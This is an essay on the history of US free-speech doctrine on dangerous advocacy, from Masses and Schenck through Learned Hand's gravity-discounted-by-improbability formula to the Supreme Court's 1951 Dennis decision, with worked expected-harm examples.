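# Weighing Grave but Unlikely Harm in Free Speech Law, from Dennis to Brandenburg to AI

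## 1917 to 1949: The first legal tests for dangerous speech

In the United States the government may sometimes punish or stop speech because of the harm it could lead to, and judges have argued for more than a century about how likely, near and serious that harm must be. A generation of cases had left the question unsettled when Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, proposed a formula in 1950. He said courts should weigh the gravity of the feared harm, discounted by its improbability, against the restriction of speech needed to avoid it. The Supreme Court adopted his formula a year later. In 1969 it adopted a stricter rule, which protects criminal advocacy (speech that urges others to break the law) unless the speaker aims at imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Hand's formula is still of interest because some feared harms are improbable but enormous, and some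 people now count a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence among them.

### The First Amendment and its standards of review

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution, reprinted in Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, forbids Congress to make any law "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". It limits governments, not private persons, and since the 1920s the Supreme Court has applied its speech guarantee to the states as well. It allows some regulation, and the outcome of many modern cases depends on which of two standards the judge applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* defines both. Under strict scrutiny the government must prove that its law is the least speech-restrictive means of serving a compelling interest. Under intermediate scrutiny it must prove that the law serves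 an important interest and is not substantially broader than necessary.

The Congressional Research Service notes in a separate briefing that laws singling out speech for its content usually face strict scrutiny, which they rarely survive. The Supreme Court held to this in March 2026 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a case about a counsellor's talk therapy. The Court explained that such laws are presumptively unconstitutional, according to the Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. Laws that apply regardless of content usually face the milder standard.

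A prior restraint is an order or rule that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. Americans wanted to avoid the English licensing system, which lapsed in 1695 and under which nobody could print anything without the approval of state or church. Courts still apply a "heavy presumption" against any prior restraint, a phrase quoted in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a prior restraint on the press but allowed for exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships, as First Amendment Watch recounts.

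The judges who decided the first cases on dangerous speech did not yet have the two levels of scrutiny. They had to decide how much danger justified punishing speech, and whether a court or a legislature should measure that danger. This was difficult because speech rarely does its harm directly. A pamphlet against conscription hurts an army only if somebody reads it, agrees with it and then refuses to serve, and none of this may have happened by the time of the trial. If the government had to wait for the harm, it would often act too late. But almost any attack on a law makes somebody a little more willing to break it, so a power to punish every harmful tendency would cover most political criticism.

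The first legal tests for dangerous speech arose during the First World War and the years just after it, when federal and state prosecutors charged large numbers of socialists, anarchists and pacifists. The Attorney General reported 877 convictions out of 1,956 cases for 1919 and 1920, according to the American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to Justice Holmes' Dissenting Opinion on the Abrams v. United States*.

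### From the words to the danger, 1917 to 1919

In July 1917, as a federal trial judge, Hand gave one of the earliest answers, which did not consider probability. The postmaster of New York had refused to carry the August issue of *The Masses*, a revolutionary monthly, saying it violated the Espionage Act, which had become law in June. The Act prohibited making false statements meant to interfere with the armed forces, wilfully causing insubordination or mutiny in them, and wilfully obstructing recruitment.

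Hand (1917), in *Masses Pub. Co. v. Patten*, conceded nearly everything the government said about the effects of attacks on the war. He accepted that they sapped morale at home and encouraged the enemy, and that soldiers who thought the war unjust would be more prone to disobey. But if such effects were enough, the Espionage Act would outlaw all hostile criticism of the war, and he would not believe that Congress meant that without the clearest language. He therefore read the Act, so far as it touched opinion, to reach only direct advocacy of resistance. He defined counseling an act as urging people that it is their duty or their interest to do it. He recognized that words could be "the triggers of action" as well as the keys of persuasion, but he did not count speech that stopped short of urging as a trigger.

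The magazine contained a poem in honour of Emma Goldman and Alexander Berkman, two anarchists then in prison, and several paragraphs praising men who refused the draft. Hand thought readers might come to admire such people and even imitate them, but he found nothing in the text saying they had a duty to do so. If expressing admiration were a crime, he reasoned, a person could lawfully praise the Quakers, whom the draft law excused, but go to prison for praising others who held the same convictions.

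A judge can apply this test by reading the page, without guessing what a crowd or a conscript will do next. But because the test ignores the effects of speech, it protects a skilled agitator who never quite tells people to resist, however many follow him, and not a crank who says it to an empty street. Hand also said that he was only interpreting a statute, and he left open the possibility that Congress could suppress far more in wartime. An appeals judge stayed his ruling in August 1917 and the appeals court reversed it in November, as FIRE's *Masses Publishing Co. v. Patten* recounts. By 1950 Hand himself had moved from judging the words to weighing their effects.

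In *Schenck v. United States*, the Supreme Court focused on the effect a leaflet was expected to have. Charles Schenck, general secretary of the Socialist Party's office in Philadelphia, had arranged to print about 15,000 leaflets for men whom draft boards had passed for service. One side compared a conscript to a convict but, in form at least, proposed only peaceful steps such as a petition for repeal. The other side was headed "Assert Your Rights". Hand's test might well have protected the leaflet. Holmes (1919), writing for a unanimous Court, reasoned that nobody would have sent it without wanting some effect, and that the only effect one could expect on drafted men was to make them obstruct the draft.

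Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes admitted that in peacetime the defendants would have been within their rights. But he wrote that protection for speech depends on the circumstances, and gave the example of a man "falsely shouting fire in a theatre and causing a panic". Courts should ask whether the words, in their setting, "create a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may lawfully prevent, which he called a question of "proximity and degree". An attempt to cause such harm could be punished even if it failed.

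Those sentences supplied the vocabulary for the next fifty years but settled little. The theatre is an easy case because panic is likely, follows within seconds, and may kill people. It gives no guidance on harm that is likely but trivial, or terrible but far off. Holmes also did not estimate how many of the men who got the leaflet would resist. Milestone Documents' *Schenck v. United States* argues that he may have meant no more by "clear and present danger" than the old "bad tendency" test, under which any tendency to provoke illegal acts sufficed. Its evidence is that he used that test in two companion cases, *Frohwerk* and *Debs*.

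Critics soon objected, and Holmes listened to some of them. The law professor Zechariah Chafee persuaded him that restricting speech would harm the country more than the vague dangers of unpopular doctrines would, and Hand was among the acquaintances who nudged him, according to the ABA Journal. In November 1919 the Court voted seven to two to uphold the convictions of Jacob Abrams and others for two leaflets against the American intervention in revolutionary Russia. One leaflet called on workers in ammunition factories to join a general strike. The sentences were twenty years. This time Holmes dissented, and Justice Louis Brandeis joined him.

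Holmes's text, which the American Institute in Taiwan reprints, tightened the test in two ways. The danger now had to be a "present danger of immediate evil", and Holmes wrote that no one could suppose a "silly leaflet by an unknown man" posed one. The speaker also had to intend the harm in a strict sense. A patriot who thinks the army is wasting money on aeroplanes may successfully campaign to cut production, and so hinder the war, without aiming to hinder it. However, Holmes also held that a speaker who does intend the immediate evil may be punishable as for an attempt, even if the danger is slight.

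Holmes justified this strict standard by arguing that people who remember how many confidently held beliefs have been overturned should let ideas compete, because the best test of truth is whether an idea can win acceptance. He concluded that the government must tolerate even opinions "that we loathe and believe to be fraught with death", unless they threaten such immediate interference with the law that only an immediate check can save the country. Believing that an opinion will lead to deaths is therefore not enough by itself to justify suppressing it. Holmes did not say whether a less immediate threat might be enough if more deaths were expected.

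### Legislatures, courts and the size of the evil, 1925 to 1941

A majority of the Court soon sided with the government. Benjamin Gitlow had published a "Left Wing Manifesto" calling for communist revolution, and New York convicted him under a statute against advocating the violent overthrow of government. The National Constitution Center notes that no violence resulted from the manifesto. In *Gitlow v. New York* (Sanford, 1925), the Court assumed for the first time that freedom of speech binds the states, but upheld the conviction. Justice Edward Sanford argued that the legislature had already judged this class of speech dangerous enough to punish, and that courts must give its judgment great weight. Under this reasoning, once the statute was upheld, courts could not consider whether a particular manifesto was likely to cause harm.

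Sanford justified this deference by the gravity of the possible harm. A state cannot weigh each utterance on "a jeweler's scale", he wrote, since one revolutionary spark may smoulder and then burst into a conflagration, so the state may suppress the danger "in its incipiency". He quoted an Illinois court's argument that if a government could act only once its overthrow had become certain, its right to defend itself would arise only when no prosecutors or courts were left to enforce it. This is a serious point about any harm from which there is no recovery. But Sanford did not discount the harm for being unlikely. Because a revolution would be so bad, he let the state treat all revolutionary advocacy alike, including speech that had no realistic chance of starting one.

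Holmes, again dissenting with Brandeis, replied that "Every idea is an incitement", since any belief leads to action unless something outweighs it. He would have protected Gitlow's "redundant discourse" because it had no chance of starting a *present* conflagration. If the country was destined to accept proletarian dictatorship in the long run, he wrote, free speech meant letting it have its way. He said the question would have been different if the state had charged an attempt to start an uprising at once, though a court might still have to ask whether the attempt was futile.

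Two years later, Brandeis gave the fullest statement of the opposing view in an opinion that formally supported a conviction. Anita Whitney had attended a meeting in Oakland to organise a branch of the Communist Party, and California prosecuted her under its Criminal Syndicalism Act, which made it a crime to belong to a group that advocated violence to bring about political change. Sanford upheld the law with the same deference as in *Gitlow*. Brandeis disagreed with him on almost all of the law, and concurred only because Whitney had not argued at trial that there was no clear and present danger, and because there was some evidence of a conspiracy to commit immediate crimes.

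Brandeis's opinion, which the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California* excerpts at length, begins by noting that the Court had never fixed when a danger counts as clear, how remote it may be and still count as present, or how bad the evil must be. He required both reasonable ground to fear that serious evil will result and reasonable ground to believe that the danger is imminent. A rise in probability is not enough, because every denunciation of a law, and every word of approval for someone who breaks it, makes a violation somewhat more likely. Fear alone is not enough either: "Men feared witches and burnt women." A legislature's finding of danger creates only a presumption, which a defendant may rebut.

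Brandeis's reason for requiring imminence remained influential after the case. The usual cure for bad advice is good advice, which needs time to work. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". Only an emergency, in which the evil may occur before anyone can answer, justifies repression. On this view, the state must respond to a danger ten years away with argument rather than punishment, even if the danger is quite probable, because there is time for argument to work.

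Brandeis's reasoning is strongest where the harm depends on persuading people, as revolution does, and weaker where words do damage without persuading anyone. For example, if someone publishes the sailing date of a troop ship, a rebuttal does not make the date less useful to an enemy submarine. Brandeis was writing about "social, economic and political doctrine" and did not address speech that does harm without persuasion.

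To show that the seriousness of the evil is a separate question, Brandeis imagined a society that teaches that walkers have a moral right to cross unfenced wasteland. A state may make trespass a crime and punish incitement to it, but it could hardly make it a felony merely to assemble with such a society, "even if there was imminent danger that advocacy would lead to a trespass". The restriction fails because the harm is too small, even though it is likely and imminent. The political scientist Shapiro (1986) writes in *Whitney v. California* that people often cite the case for this added requirement of a serious evil.

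A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted both requirements in *Bridges v. California* (1941). California courts had fined the labour leader Harry Bridges for contempt after newspapers printed his telegram criticising a judge's decision and warning that enforcing it would bring a strike. They had also fined the publisher of the *Los Angeles Times* for editorials on pending cases. The Court reversed the convictions. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that a "reasonable tendency" to interfere with justice was not enough to justify punishment, and that the likelihood of some evil, however great, could not alone justify a restriction. He drew a working principle from the earlier cases that the evil must be "extremely serious and the degree of imminence extremely high" before speech can be punished, and he called even that the minimum protection.

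As written, *Bridges* required the harm to be both extremely serious and extremely imminent, so more of one could not make up for too little of the other. Brandeis had gone further and applied the idea to the hard case of revolution, saying that the Constitution protects people who meet to advocate one "at some date necessarily far in the future". But he said this in a concurrence, and *Bridges* concerned contempt of court, where nobody feared for the survival of the state and, as Black stressed, no legislature had identified a specific danger. The Court had not overruled *Gitlow*, in which it had excused the state from showing any likelihood of harm because the feared harm was revolution.

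The word "remote" added to the uncertainty because it can mean either late or unlikely. The argument for more speech addresses harms that would come late. It applies less well to a harm that could come soon and would be ruinous, but probably will not happen. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Bridges* that the necessary likelihood "cannot be completely captured in a formula", and at the end of the 1940s it had still not decided whether a harm's extreme gravity could make up for its remoteness.

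## 1950: Learned Hand's formula and how it works

In October 1949 a federal jury in New York convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under a law against advocating revolution. They appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, where Learned Hand was chief judge. Hand had to decide whether the gravity of a harm can make up for its remoteness, a question the Supreme Court had left open.

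### The case against the Communist leaders

The prosecutors relied on the Smith Act of 1940. The Act made it a crime to teach or advocate the "duty, necessity, desirability, or propriety" of overthrowing any American government by force, to help organise a group that taught this, or to conspire to do either (Lancaster, 1957, *Judge Hand's Views on the Free Speech Problem*). Only four members of the House voted against the final text.

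The prosecutors charged the eleven with conspiring, between April 1945 and July 1948, to organise the Party as a group that would teach and advocate violent overthrow, not with planning an uprising. The alleged crime was therefore two steps away from any violence: the defendants had agreed to build an organisation, and the organisation would persuade people to revolt at some later time.

The government took 40 days to present its case and the defendants took 75. In *United States v. Dennis et al*, Hand (1950) thought the Party's pamphlets were enough to prove that it taught that capitalists would never give up power peacefully and workers would have to take it by violence when an occasion arose. A former editor of the Party's newspaper also testified that members understood the peaceful passages in its constitution as "window-dressing". The defendants replied that they would use force only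 after winning power lawfully, to defend the new government against the old ruling class. Hand agreed that the First Amendment would protect a party that taught only this, but he found that the pamphlets flatly contradicted the defendants' account.

The prosecutors did not have to prove to the jury that a revolution was near. Defence counsel argued that teaching a doctrine could not amount to a clear and present danger, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States (1951)*. But the trial judge, Harold Medina, told the jurors not to consider whether the eleven defendants could have harmed the country, only whether they had conspired as charged and intended to overthrow the government as soon as circumstances allowed. Ronald Steiner writes in another entry there that few if any Communist sympathisers were advocating imminent violence in these years, which made the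 word "present" a problem for prosecutors.

### From remoteness to improbability

Hand began with two easy cases. The First Amendment protects a speaker who only tries to persuade, and it does not protect the leader of a mob "already ripe for riot" who gives the word to start. The Communists' teaching combined the two, trying to change people's beliefs and calling on them to act once convinced. Hand thought that courts could once have refused to protect such mixed speech. He doubted that the law would protect someone who raised money for a school and suggested getting it by fraud. But the Supreme Court had shown more "tenderness" towards political speech, so an unlawful purpose was not always enough, and Hand had to work out what else the government needed to show.

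Hand reviewed three decades of decisions. He conceded that Holmes, dissenting in *Gitlow*, had required an immediate danger even for direct incitement to rebellion, and that Brandeis in *Whitney* would have protected a conspiracy whose members were waiting for their first good opportunity. But neither had written for a majority, and the Court had never cited *Gitlow* with disapproval. Hand also noted that Holmes had emphasized how unlikely Gitlow's efforts were to succeed, and that Brandeis had wanted to leave time for discussion. He was not sure Brandeis would have said the same about conspirators who hid their purpose behind innocent words.

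*Bridges* was a greater obstacle, because a majority there had called for extremely high imminence as well as an extremely serious evil. Hand wrote, in only a few lines, that abuse of a judge affects a pending case soon or not at all, so the contempt cases did not help to decide how near a danger must be. This fairly describes the facts in *Bridges*, but it does not answer Justice Black's demand for both imminence and seriousness.

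Hand found more support in *American Communications Association v. Douds*, decided earlier in 1950. The Supreme Court had upheld a federal statute that withheld certain benefits from unions unless their officers swore they were not Communists. Hand read the decision as weighing the danger of political strikes against the burden on political activity. He concluded that "clear and present danger" had no fixed meaning and required judges to compare the interests at stake in each case. He wrote that they should decide whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," is great enough to justify the restriction on speech needed to prevent the harm.

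Hand explained that he had deliberately chosen "improbability" over "remoteness". If two harms are equally probable, he argued, it would be "wholly irrational" to prevent the immediate one and tolerate the later one, unless one cares nothing for future people. Delay still mattered as evidence, since something may weaken the effect of the words in the meantime, and a long forecast is less reliable than a short one. Imminence became one factor for a judge to consider when estimating probability, rather than a separate requirement.

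Hand changed Brandeis's argument more than he admitted. Brandeis had ruled out punishment while there was still time to answer the speaker. Under Hand's version, a judge who expects the answer to fail can allow punishment immediately.

### The danger in the summer of 1948

Hand then asked "how long a government, having discovered such a conspiracy, must wait". He described the Party as a disciplined organisation with thousands of adherents, whose leaders would strike as soon as they thought they could win, and not before. If the government could act only against an imminent attack, he argued, the conspirators could prepare freely and choose a moment when the country was divided, short of money or busy abroad. Sanford had argued much the same in *Gitlow*, but Hand, unlike Sanford, also asked how probable the attack was in the summer of 1948, when the grand jury indicted the eleven.

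Hand relied on world events to judge how probable the danger was. In his account, the Soviet Union was by far the strongest power in Europe, Communist parties were active across most of the western half of the continent, and the American party worked closely with them. Only the unexpected success of the airlift had kept the Western powers from being driven out of Berlin, and any border skirmish or diplomatic quarrel might lead to war. Hand wrote that he could not see how anyone could ask for "a more probable danger" without waiting for the eve of hostilities. He accepted that public discussion might be a sufficient remedy in ordinary times and against weaker groups, but not against the American Communist Party.

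Most of this evidence bears on the chance of a war with the Soviet Union. To overthrow the government, the Party would also have had to attempt a revolt during that war and defeat the authorities with a few thousand committed members. As evidence for these further steps, Hand said that similar preparations had helped to bring down governments abroad in the previous thirty years, but he did not compare those countries with the United States. Lancaster summarises Louis Boudin's long attack on the opinion, in which Boudin disputed Hand's history and argued that the jury should have decided how imminent the danger was.

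Hand answered only half of the objection about the jury. He wrote that the probability of the evil is a question of fact, but that weighing the evil against the repression is a choice between public interests, which Congress had left to judges. If juries made that choice, different juries would reach different results and no higher court could correct them. But Medina had not asked the jurors about the probability either, and the appeals judges estimated it themselves from the international news.

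Judge Chase, one of the other two judges on the appeal, agreed with the result but thought Hand had protected too much speech. He would have followed *Gitlow* directly and let Congress judge the danger. The two approaches differ on a "half crazy zealot on a soap box" who calls for an immediate march on Washington. Hand recognised that the words of the Smith Act covered such a speaker, but under his formula the speaker should go free because he has no chance of success. In that respect, the formula was stricter on the government than *Gitlow*.

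Early reviewers mostly compared Hand's formula with Holmes's test and found it weaker. Lancaster quotes one who called it a test of "clear and probable danger" and another who warned that it would let the government suppress words that posed no imminent threat.

### Why the author of *Masses* wrote it

Thirty years earlier, Hand had wanted the opposite kind of rule. In a 1921 letter, he told Zechariah Chafee that he preferred a formula that was "hard, conventional, difficult to evade" (quoted in Blasi (2018), *Learned Hand's Seven Other Ideas about the Freedom of Speech*). He distrusted flexible tests because he expected judges and juries to misuse them when the public was afraid. His *Masses* test had been hard in this sense, but in 1950, when the country was afraid of communism, he gave judges a test that relies almost entirely on prediction and judgment.

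The University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States* credits Hand's biographer, Gerald Gunther, with the explanation that Hand took seriously his duty to follow the Supreme Court, though privately he still preferred *Masses*. This fits his conduct after the appeals court reversed him in 1917, when he accepted its ruling in his next Espionage Act case but read it as narrowly as he could. By 1950 the Supreme Court had been using the language of clear and present danger for three decades, and a lower court could not replace it with the *Masses* test.

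Hand's formula did not come from precedent alone, however. Chase upheld the same convictions under the same precedents without replacing remoteness with improbability. Hand made that change because he believed a later harm counts as much as an earlier one. He had also come to regard weighing interests as normal work for judges. In a 1943 antitrust case against the Associated Press, he wrote that courts sometimes balance opposed interests, and that most of the law of torts, which deals with civil wrongs such as negligence, had grown out of that process.

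*Masses* would probably not have protected these defendants. It covered speech that stopped short of urging people to break the law, and the jury had found that the eleven organised a party to teach violent revolution. Hand could read the Espionage Act narrowly in 1917 because its text did not mention this kind of advocacy, but Congress had named it in the Smith Act. So in *Dennis* he applied the formula to people who were already urging violence, and the government had to prove more than that advocacy. But the formula's wording does not limit it to such cases, and a later judge could use it against speech that does not urge anyone to act.

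### The barge and the inequality

Hand had made a similar comparison in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944, a deckhand and a harbourmaster from a tug readjusted the ropes holding the barge *Anna C* to its pier in New York harbour. The ropes soon gave way, and six barges, including the *Anna C*, drifted downriver. A tanker's propeller tore a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who was supposed to look after the barge, had left 21 hours before the accident, so nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The judges had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame.

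Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

Hand put no figures into this negligence formula. He observed that a storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, and that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times. He held that the barge's owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours.

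The formula of 1950 has the same parts, and Hand used the word "gravity" in both opinions. Written the same way, it allows a restriction on speech if

C < P × G.

Here G is the gravity of the feared evil, P is the probability that it will occur if the speech continues, and C is the burden imposed by the restriction needed to avoid it. The product P × G is the expected harm.

This algebra is a reconstruction, since Hand used no numbers or inequalities in *Dennis* and said that judges should appraise the competing interests "qualitatively". But he restated the test as a comparison, asking whether "the mischief of the repression" exceeds the discounted evil, and Steiner also reads the discount as multiplication.

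Judges have much less evidence for applying the formula in speech cases than in harbour cases. A barge owner knows a bargee's wages, and enough barges have drifted loose in harbours to allow a rough estimate of P. Nobody in 1948 had a comparable record of Communist revolts in the United States. In the barge case, the harm had also already happened, and the owner stood to lose only money. The Communist leaders faced prison for a harm that might never happen.

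### A worked example

Suppose a campaign of speech has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm, and stopping the campaign would do 50 units of harm by suppressing speech. The expected harm from the disaster is 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 units. Because 50 is less than 100, the formula allows the restriction, even though the disaster would almost certainly not have happened without it.

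Now suppose that other people carry on the campaign, so that the restriction only lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.08%. It then averts 0.0002 × 100,000 = 20 units of expected harm. It still costs 50, so it does more harm than good and should fail. A version that captures this is

C < (P₀ − P₁) × G,

where P₀ is the probability without the restriction and P₁ the probability with it. On these figures a restriction is worth its cost only if it cuts the probability by more than half, to below 0.05%.

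Hand's wording leaves it unclear which version he meant. An invasion of free speech that is "necessary to avoid the danger" sounds like one that removes the danger completely. In that case P₁ is zero and the two versions agree. But when he restated the test, he compared the repression with the whole discounted evil and did not mention how much of it the repression would prevent.

Hand had been more careful in the barge case, where he considered whether having a bargee aboard would have prevented each harm. He found that the men from the tug would have ignored the bargee's protests, so the bargee's absence had not caused the barges to break loose, and the owner could recover in full for the collision damage. But a bargee could have prevented the sinking by finding the leak and calling for help, so the owner had to bear a third of that loss. In *Dennis*, Hand wrote that it was not for the court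 to say whether the prosecution would weaken the Communist movement or whether it "only creates more disciples". Yet the answer could decide the case. If a prosecution raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.12%, it would add 20 units of expected harm to the 50 units of lost speech.

It is also unclear what the 50 units should include. They might cover only the words of the people whom the government silences, or also what others become afraid to say and what the public never gets to hear. Hand recognized why such losses matter when he wrote, early in the opinion, that official views may be wrong and that free criticism is perhaps the best way to correct them. But when he applied the formula, he described the danger at length and did not estimate what the country would lose by restricting speech. If that loss were 150 units in the example instead of 50, even a restriction that removed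 the danger entirely would fail. Richard Posner, a judge and legal economist, later divided this loss into separate terms.

The result depends just as heavily on the estimate of probability. At 0.01%, the expected harm in the example is 10 and the restriction fails, while at 1% it is 1,000 and the restriction passes easily. A court probably could not have told whether the chance of a revolution was 0.01% or 1%. Hand admitted that "all prophecy is a guess" and that courts would sometimes get the balance wrong, but he thought they could not avoid the responsibility.

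The graver the harm, the smaller the probability the formula requires. If a restriction would remove the danger entirely, the probability need only exceed C divided by G, which is 0.05% in the example. For a disaster of 10 million units, a probability above one in 200,000 would be enough. The formula has no probability floor, a minimum likelihood below which even the gravest harm does not count. Hand came close to suggesting one when he discussed the evidence that Medina had excluded. He allowed that a great mass of peaceful teaching might make a resort to violence "too improbable to count". He did not say how improbable that would be, and he did not need to in this case, because he thought the danger from the Communist Party was about as probable as a danger could be before the eve of a war.

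## 1951: The Supreme Court adopts the formula in Dennis

The Supreme Court heard the Communist leaders' appeal in December 1950 and upheld their convictions on 4 June 1951, by six votes to two. Justice Clark took no part. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted Hand's formula word for word in *Dennis v. United States*, but only Justices Reed, Burton and Minton joined his opinion, so the formula had the support of four of the eight justices who voted. Felix Frankfurter and Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions for their own reasons, without accepting the formula. Hugo Black and William Douglas dissented.

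Before hearing the case, the justices agreed to consider only whether the Smith Act, in itself or as applied to the eleven defendants, violated the First Amendment or was too vague. They would not review whether the evidence supported the verdict or whether the trial had been fair. Black complained that this excluded two grounds for reversal, the discriminatory selection of the jury pool and the presence of a juror who had been "violently hostile" to the defendants. This limit also meant that the justices had to start from the jury's finding that the defendants intended to overthrow the government by force "as speedily as circumstances would permit". All but one of the eleven faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

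### Vinson's case for acting early

Vinson first argued that the Smith Act punishes advocacy, not discussion. Medina, the trial judge, had told the jurors they could not convict anyone for peaceful study and that a university course on the Party's books would be lawful. But Vinson conceded that the convictions punished something with "an element of speech", so he had to explain what "clear and present danger" required. He noted that in many cases where the Court had used this or a similar test to protect speakers, the state had too little at stake. In one, it had wanted schoolchildren to salute the flag. In *Dennis*, the government's survival was at stake. He called this the "ultimate value of any society", because a society that cannot protect itself from armed attack cannot protect anything else.

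Vinson also wrote that the test could not mean that the government must wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". If it knows that a group is training its members to strike when the leaders give the word, it may act at once. He thought that Holmes and Brandeis had never faced such a threat. In *Gitlow* they had dealt with an isolated event, while the Court in 1951 faced an organisation built for revolution "in the context of world crisis after crisis". The facts did differ, but that does not answer Brandeis's argument that the remedy for bad advice is more speech while there is time for it. Vinson repeated the principle that speech can rebut speech, but did not explain why rebuttal would fail against the Party.

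Vinson wrote of Hand's formula, "We adopt this statement of the rule", explaining that it covered the factors he considered relevant and related them to one another. He did not mention that Hand had deliberately replaced "remoteness" with "improbability". In a single paragraph applying the formula, he wrote that the Party was highly organised, its members were ready to obey a call to action, world conditions were inflammable, similar uprisings had occurred abroad, and relations with the Communist countries were "touch-and-go". He did not assess the value of the speech that the convictions would suppress, so he addressed only one side of the comparison.

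### A discount that leaves out the chance of success

The defendants had argued that the government could easily put down any rebellion. Vinson replied that even an attempt "doomed from the outset" does enough physical and political damage that Congress may prevent it. He therefore rejected the idea that "success or probability of success is the criterion". Two paragraphs later, he adopted a rule that discounts the evil by its improbability.

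The two statements are consistent if the evil is the attempt rather than the overthrow itself. Vinson's conclusion supports this reading, since he held that the conspiracy created a clear and present danger "of an attempt to overthrow the Government". A judge would then discount the gravity of an attempt by the probability that the Party would make one, regardless of its chance of success. That is sensible up to a point, because a failed uprising can kill many people.

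But a judge who uses the probability of an attempt must also use the gravity of an attempt, and most attempts would fail. Vinson based the gravity of the evil on the survival of society, which only a successful revolution would end. Suppose that a failed revolt would do 1,000 units of harm and a successful one 1,000,000, that the Party had a 10% chance of attempting one, and that one attempt in 10,000 would succeed. The expected harm is about 100 units from failed attempts and 10 from successful ones. A judge who multiplies the 10% chance of an attempt by the full gravity of an overthrow gets 100,000 units, roughly 900 times too much. Vinson used no numbers, but his reasoning allows this mistake.

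The chance of success also affects the chance of an attempt. Hand had said that nobody in his senses would strike before success seemed possible. If so, a party with almost no prospect of winning was also unlikely to try. Vinson replied that revolutionaries strike when they *think* the time is ripe, and they may be wrong. But he gave no idea of how badly these particular leaders were likely to misjudge, which a court would need in order to apply his argument.

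Vinson still gave some weight to a group's strength. Near the end of his opinion, he promised that the Court would look carefully at any conviction where it doubted the defendants' "power to bring about the evil". Joseph Fornieri, introducing the case for Teaching American History, places Vinson's test between Holmes's test and the older bad tendency test. Where the feared evil is a revolt, and even a hopeless one counts, Vinson's version seems closer to bad tendency.

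### Frankfurter and the judgment of Congress

Frankfurter thought Vinson and Hand had misdescribed the precedents. The defendants relied on the Court's repeated statements that danger must be imminent, and he wrote that it would be unfair to answer them by reinterpreting "clear" and "present" to mean an entertainable "probability". He attached an appendix of passages from eight cases to show why people believed the danger had to be imminent. In one, *Craig v. Harney* (1947), the Court had said that the danger "must not be remote or even probable; it must immediately imperil". Frankfurter himself disliked such statements and called them "uncritical libertarian generalities".

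Justice Frankfurter wanted judges to weigh the competing interests openly, without a formula. He considered speech that urges violent overthrow to be of low value. As evidence of the danger, he cited the FBI director's figure of at least 60,000 Communist Party members in 1947, a Canadian royal commission's finding that a Soviet spy network had recruited mainly from the Communist movement, and the case of the spy Klaus Fuchs. He admitted in a footnote that little reliable evidence showed the American Party had itself recruited spies.

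Frankfurter, unlike Vinson, also described the harm the convictions would do. People who preach revolution often criticise real defects in society as well. Punishing them would frighten loyal citizens who wanted some of the same reforms, and he called it "self-delusion" to think otherwise.

But Frankfurter deferred to Congress's weighing of the interests over his own. He argued that courts do not represent the public and that nobody can measure these interests, so judges may overturn Congress's choice only if it has no reasonable basis. He added that judges lack the knowledge of state secrets they would need to base a ruling on "events still in the womb of time." Still, he said the decision would not allow the government to use the Smith Act on facts like those in *Gitlow*.

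Frankfurter also doubted that the prosecution was wise. He quoted at length from an article that the diplomat George Kennan had published eight days before the decision. Kennan described the American Communist Party as a tiny minority with no real contact with public feeling, and thought the worst danger was that Americans would become like the Communists they were fighting. Frankfurter still upheld the convictions because he treated wisdom as a matter for Congress. Black objected that reviewing laws only for reasonableness would reduce the First Amendment to "little more than an admonition to Congress".

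### Jackson on street corners and conspiracies

Jackson wanted to keep the danger test unchanged for the kind of case Holmes had designed it for, such as a hot-headed speech on a street corner or a few inflammatory pamphlets. A judge in such a case need not predict anything, because the danger "has matured by the time of trial or it was never present".

Justice Jackson thought the clear and present danger test did not suit a disciplined organisation that works in secret. He described how the Communist Party in Czechoslovakia used its free speech while placing its people in the police, the unions and the information services, then took power almost without bloodshed. To apply the test to the American Communist Party, he argued, judges would have to predict how well its propaganda would work, when its leaders would choose to move, how quickly the government would decay, and whether a fascist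 movement would act first. He wrote that the answers would reflect "our own political predilections and nothing more". He also thought that if the courts waited until action was plainly imminent, they would be too late to stop it.

Jackson relied instead on the law of conspiracy, under which an agreement to commit a crime is itself a crime, even if the plan could never have worked. Prosecutors can convict businesses of conspiring to monopolise a market, for example, without showing that they had the power to do it. Jackson saw no reason to demand more proof when the target was the government. Douglas answered that ordinary conspirators agree to act, while these defendants had agreed only to teach and advocate, so Jackson was making "speech do service for deeds". Jackson thought Congress's power to punish violent overthrow was enough to let it punish teaching people to attempt it.

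His point about prediction is persuasive, but it counts against Vinson's opinion as much as against the defendants, and it does not by itself favour the government. If a court cannot tell whether a danger exists, one could equally conclude that the government has failed to justify the restriction. Brandeis had placed that burden on the government in *Whitney*.

Jackson also had "little faith" that the convictions would do much good. "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists", he wrote, noting that the Nazis had taken power in Germany although the courts had declared their party illegal. His doubt matters under the formula Vinson adopted from Hand, but Vinson did not discuss whether the convictions would reduce the danger.

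### The dissents

Black objected to the weighing itself. The government had charged the leaders only with agreeing to "talk and publish certain ideas at a later date", and he considered punishing them for that a form of prior censorship. He wrote that the founders knew free expression was dangerous but thought its benefits worth the risk. He believed that the danger test was the minimum protection the First Amendment requires, and that the majority had gone below it out of fear. He hoped that a later Court would restore First Amendment freedoms in "calmer times".

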